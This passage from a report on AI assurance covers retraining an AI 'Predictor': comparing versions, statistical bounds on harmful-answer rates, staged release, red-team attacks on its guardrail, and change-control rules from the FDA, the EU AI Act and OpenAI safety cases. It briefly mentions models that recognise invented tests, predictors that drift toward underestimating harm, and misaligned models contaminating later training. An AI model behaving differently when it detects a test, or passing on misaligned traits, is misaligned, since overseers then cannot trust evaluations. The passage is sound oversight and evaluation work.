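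4. Test whether statements mean what people think they mean. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, that contradictory statements get consistent probabilities, and that the Predictor distinguishes "the compound is toxic" from "a journal reported that the compound is toxic".
5. Compare the answers that changed with the changes the new evidence should have caused.
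6. Attack the guardrail with questions about harm, including combinations of subjects such as chemistry and medicine.
7. Release in stages, keeping the old weights, corpus and scaffold settings ready for a return.

The fifth step needs a forecast of how the answers should change. The scaffold can get one by reweighting the old version's stored theories in the 2025 design, or by putting the new records in the old version's query in the 2026 design. The table shows four questions a reviewer might see, with illustrative numbers.

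| Question | Old version | Old version given the new evidence | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next assay of compound 14 be positive? | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Will the next assay of compound 15 be positive? | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Will a heated sample of compound 14 test positive? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Is compound 22 toxic? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The new version looks right about compound 14 at room temperature, but it seems to have missed the evidence about compound 15. On heated samples, it may have learned that the compound breaks down, which no stored theory predicted. Learning such things is a good reason to retrain. The fall in compound 22's toxicity estimate is more worrying, because no new record mentions that compound. The last two answers both depart from the old version's forecast, so reviewers can use the comparison only to decide which questions to investigate.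 They can then ask for the Explainer's statements and look for the records behind them.

Some differences between versions are due to chance. If the developer trains two copies on the same data with different random seeds, and their answers typically differ by 0.2 in log-odds, reviewers might flag only gaps above 0.6. Among 10,000 questions, about 27 would still exceed that threshold by chance. Compound 22's estimate fell by 2.1, which is well above it.

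The direction of the flagged changes matters too. Suppose reviewers can't explain 40 changes in estimates of harm, and 31 of them make something look safer. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 31 would make something look safer in only about one round in 3,000. The errors may share a single innocent cause, such as a mislabelled set of toxicity records. But a predictor that consistently underestimates harm would be dangerous, so the release should wait until someone has found the cause. Comparing the old and new versions can't detect an error they share, so the harm tests also need answers from direct measurements.

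### What a clean test result shows

If a version gives a harmful answer with probability f on each independent test, it passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on f is the value at which this falls to 0.05:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. One failure raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

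A limit of 0.1 per cent is weak if people ask a million questions a month, because it allows up to 1,000 harmful answers in that month. It also applies only to questions like those in the test. If a fault appears only when a query combines a certain drug with a certain disease, 3,000 ordinary questions may never trigger it. Real past queries make better tests than invented ones, partly because even a network without memory may recognize the style of an invented test.

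A developer who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the limits for all versions hold needs more tests per version, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. With K versions, the chance of error for each limit has to fall to 0.05/K. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, this takes about 5,500 tests without a failure for each of 12 versions, or 7,800 for each of 120.

Staged release can catch some faults that the tests miss. A version that gives a harmful answer to one query in 5,000 would pass 3,000 tests without a failure 55 per cent of the time. If the operator then gives it 1 per cent of the million monthly queries, it should produce two harmful answers a month on average, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. A full release would produce 200 a month. Staged release helps only if someone notices the harmful answers, and harm from a bad toxicity estimate may take years to appear.

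A staged release also selects versions based on what happened after people used them, which consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid. A single decision about whether to keep a version adds at most one bit of information about those outcomes to the selection. The operator can limit this effect by writing down the grounds for withdrawal beforehand and restricting them to harm and malfunction, not forecast accuracy.

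When a version fails its safety tests, the developer should find out why before training another with a new random seed. Suppose the tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous versions and pass every safe one. If 1 per cent of training runs produce dangerous versions, about one passing version in 1,000 is dangerous. If something in the procedure makes half of all runs dangerous, the figure is one in 11. A version is 50 times as likely to fail in the second case, so a failure is a reason to suspect the procedure.

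### What monthly rounds would cost

In the earlier example, each round costs $200,000, of which $50,000 is for assurance. The ten-month schedule costs an average of $40,000 a month, including $5,000 for assurance. Monthly rounds would raise the average to $202,000 a month. Assurance alone would cost $50,000 a month, while the cost of staleness would fall by only $18,000 a month.

Releasing more versions also makes each one's assurance more expensive. Suppose a harm test costs $10 because a person has to judge the answer, and reviewing the data and the run costs $20,000 per version. A developer who wants the joint 95 per cent limit then pays $98,000 for each of 120 monthly versions, or about $11.8 million over ten years. With only 12 versions in that time, the developer pays $75,000 for each, or $900,000 in total. Programs could grade questions with known answers for much less, but these aren't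 usually the questions that worry people.

Testing also takes time. If the tests take three weeks and the staged release takes six, a monthly schedule always has two or three versions in progress. The next version then has to be compared with one that hasn't passed yet, and the last fully checked version, which is the fallback if a newer one fails, may be three months old.

### Rules for changing a system

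Medical device regulators have already dealt with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in a device submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but significant changes outside the plan need a new review.

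The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it might not cover a predictor that only helps chemists choose assays.

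This approach suits a predictor retrained by a fixed procedure, because the developer can describe everything in advance except the data. But the data can make the new version dangerous, so a plan would also have to limit them, for instance by listing the permitted sources and kinds of record.

Rules based on the size of a change would miss some of the risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code would use a tiny fraction of that. A rule based on behaviour would do better, and OpenAI's obligations under EU rules come closer to one. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether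 to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if training after the main run changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk, but it still has to notice that the behaviour has changed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a stricter rule for frontier reinforcement learning, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. Developers would also have to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating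 data or grading answers, so that they could undo its effects. Given the subliminal learning results, such tracing is a sensible precaution for any predictor whose old versions help to train new ones.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) adds that the guidelines call for reviews of training data by people and AI agents, records that nobody can alter, and limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and consequence-invariant training rules that out for the Predictor whenever the rewards depend on the effects of its answers. The Predictor would therefore fall outside the guidelines, though most of the measures would work for it unchanged.

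By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in use. A model needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. During research it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and as a model gains wider access it relies more on evidence that the model behaves well. A retrained Predictor could go through the same stages, starting with forecasts that stay sealed until the results are in.

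A change control plan for the Predictor could combine these rules by approving in advance any retraining round that uses the reviewed code, starts from new random weights and draws its records from the listed sources, provided the new version passes the seven checks. A warm start, a new kind of record, a different scaffold or an unexplained fall in estimates of harm would end that approval, and the developer would have to redo the whole safety case.
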